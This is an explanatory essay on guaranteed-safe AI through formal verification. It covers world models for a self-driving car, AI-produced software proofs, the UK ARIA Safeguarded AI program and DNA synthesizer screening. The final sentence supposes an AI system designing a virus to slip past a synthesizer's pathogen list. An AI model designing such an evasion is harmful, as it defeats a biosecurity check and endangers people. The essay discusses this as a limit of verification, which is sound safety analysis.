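Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth but leaves the verifier with more cases to rule out. Suppose a self-driving car has to pass people on a sidewalk 2 m from its path, and the specification is that nobody may enter its path just in front of it while it is moving. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². The world model allows anyone to start toward the road at any moment, at any speed up to v. Since people may be standing anywhere along the sidewalk, the car must be able to stop in the time they need to cover 2 m. If its speed is u, in meters per second, this requires

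0.3 + u/7 ≤ 2/v.

| Fastest pedestrian the model allows | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed that can be proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 1.33 s | 26 km/h |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 0.67 s | 9 km/h |
| 6 m/s (running) | 0.33 s | 0.8 km/h |
| 10 m/s (a top sprinter) | 0.20 s | 0 km/h |

A model broad enough to cover how any person might behave can be used to prove safety only for a parked car. Drivers pass pedestrians at speed because people hardly ever sprint into the road, but a model without probabilities cannot represent how unlikely that is.

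A set of distributions can bound the error well enough for a proof. Suppose the model allows each person to move faster than a walk with any probability up to 1 in 100,000. For a car traveling at 26 km/h, the proven risk of hitting someone is at most 1 in 100,000 per person passed, or about 10% over 10,000 people. The proof depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000, which has to come from observing pedestrians, whose behavior may change. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

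Engineers can also change the street, for example by adding a railing. If the railing takes at least 2 seconds to climb, the car can provably travel at 48 km/h and pass even the sprinter safely. The model still includes the same people, but the railing limits what they can do, and engineers can measure it far more reliably than they can predict how a crowd will behave.

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic raised the same problem for software. If the world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with a zero-day, a security flaw its makers do not yet know about, a conservative verifier has to reject all code. The critic thought that a model that could distinguish them would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it was checking.

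The reply was that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modeling the whole planet. The critic answered that the variables in a safety specification can depend on almost anything else.

Some safety specifications depend on more of the world than others. "The system never sends data outside this channel" depends on some hardware and software, while "the system never causes anyone harm" depends on much of the world. The bridge example works because the proof assumes the magnitude of the earthquake. The proof doesn't establish whether a stronger earthquake will strike.

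### Cheaper proofs about software

AI systems can now prove that code is free of some kinds of flaw. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs starting from 239 specified entry points will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 MB and programs running on a model of a RISC-V processor with Linux. A program that accepted the wrong password without crashing could still pass.

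Even these proofs rely on a model of something outside the code, but the model is unusually good. Chip designers start from a written description of what each instruction should do and build the processor to match it. They can also test chips and discard any that don't match the description. Biologists and economists instead have to fit a model to a system that nobody designed.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modeling. The new proofs are evidence that AI helps with proving, but they do not test how much it helps with modeling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as readable programs, which would also reduce the work of building them. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties, and checking it still requires real-world data. As proofs take less work, establishing the world model's accuracy becomes a larger share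 of the work that remains.

### Which applications the UK program chose

One attempt to build the necessary tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched. It originally planned to demonstrate AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees in physical applications, and sought teams to work on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

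ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the program because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modeling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects continue, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains.

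ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now concentrates on cybersecurity. In late 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In its continuing call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system, which can reveal what the assumptions left out.

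ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to model physical systems. Still, the first demonstrations will take place where world models are most accurate. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's updated plan of May 2026, cites an earlier American project in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. That result concerned software security rather than flight safety.

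The program is due to end in 2027. Ammann, who now directs it, hopes to return to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices as the tools improve. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A model of an epidemic could be free of contradictions and still predict the wrong number of deaths.

In DNA synthesis, what engineers must model depends on the claim they want to prove. To prove that a synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, they need a model of the machine, its software and anyone who might tamper with it. They can inspect the machine and redesign any part that is hard to model. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would also need a model of how any possible sequence could affect human bodies. The narrower proof may be within reach. It would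 rule out the synthesizer making smallpox to order, but not a new virus that an AI system designed to differ from everything on the list.
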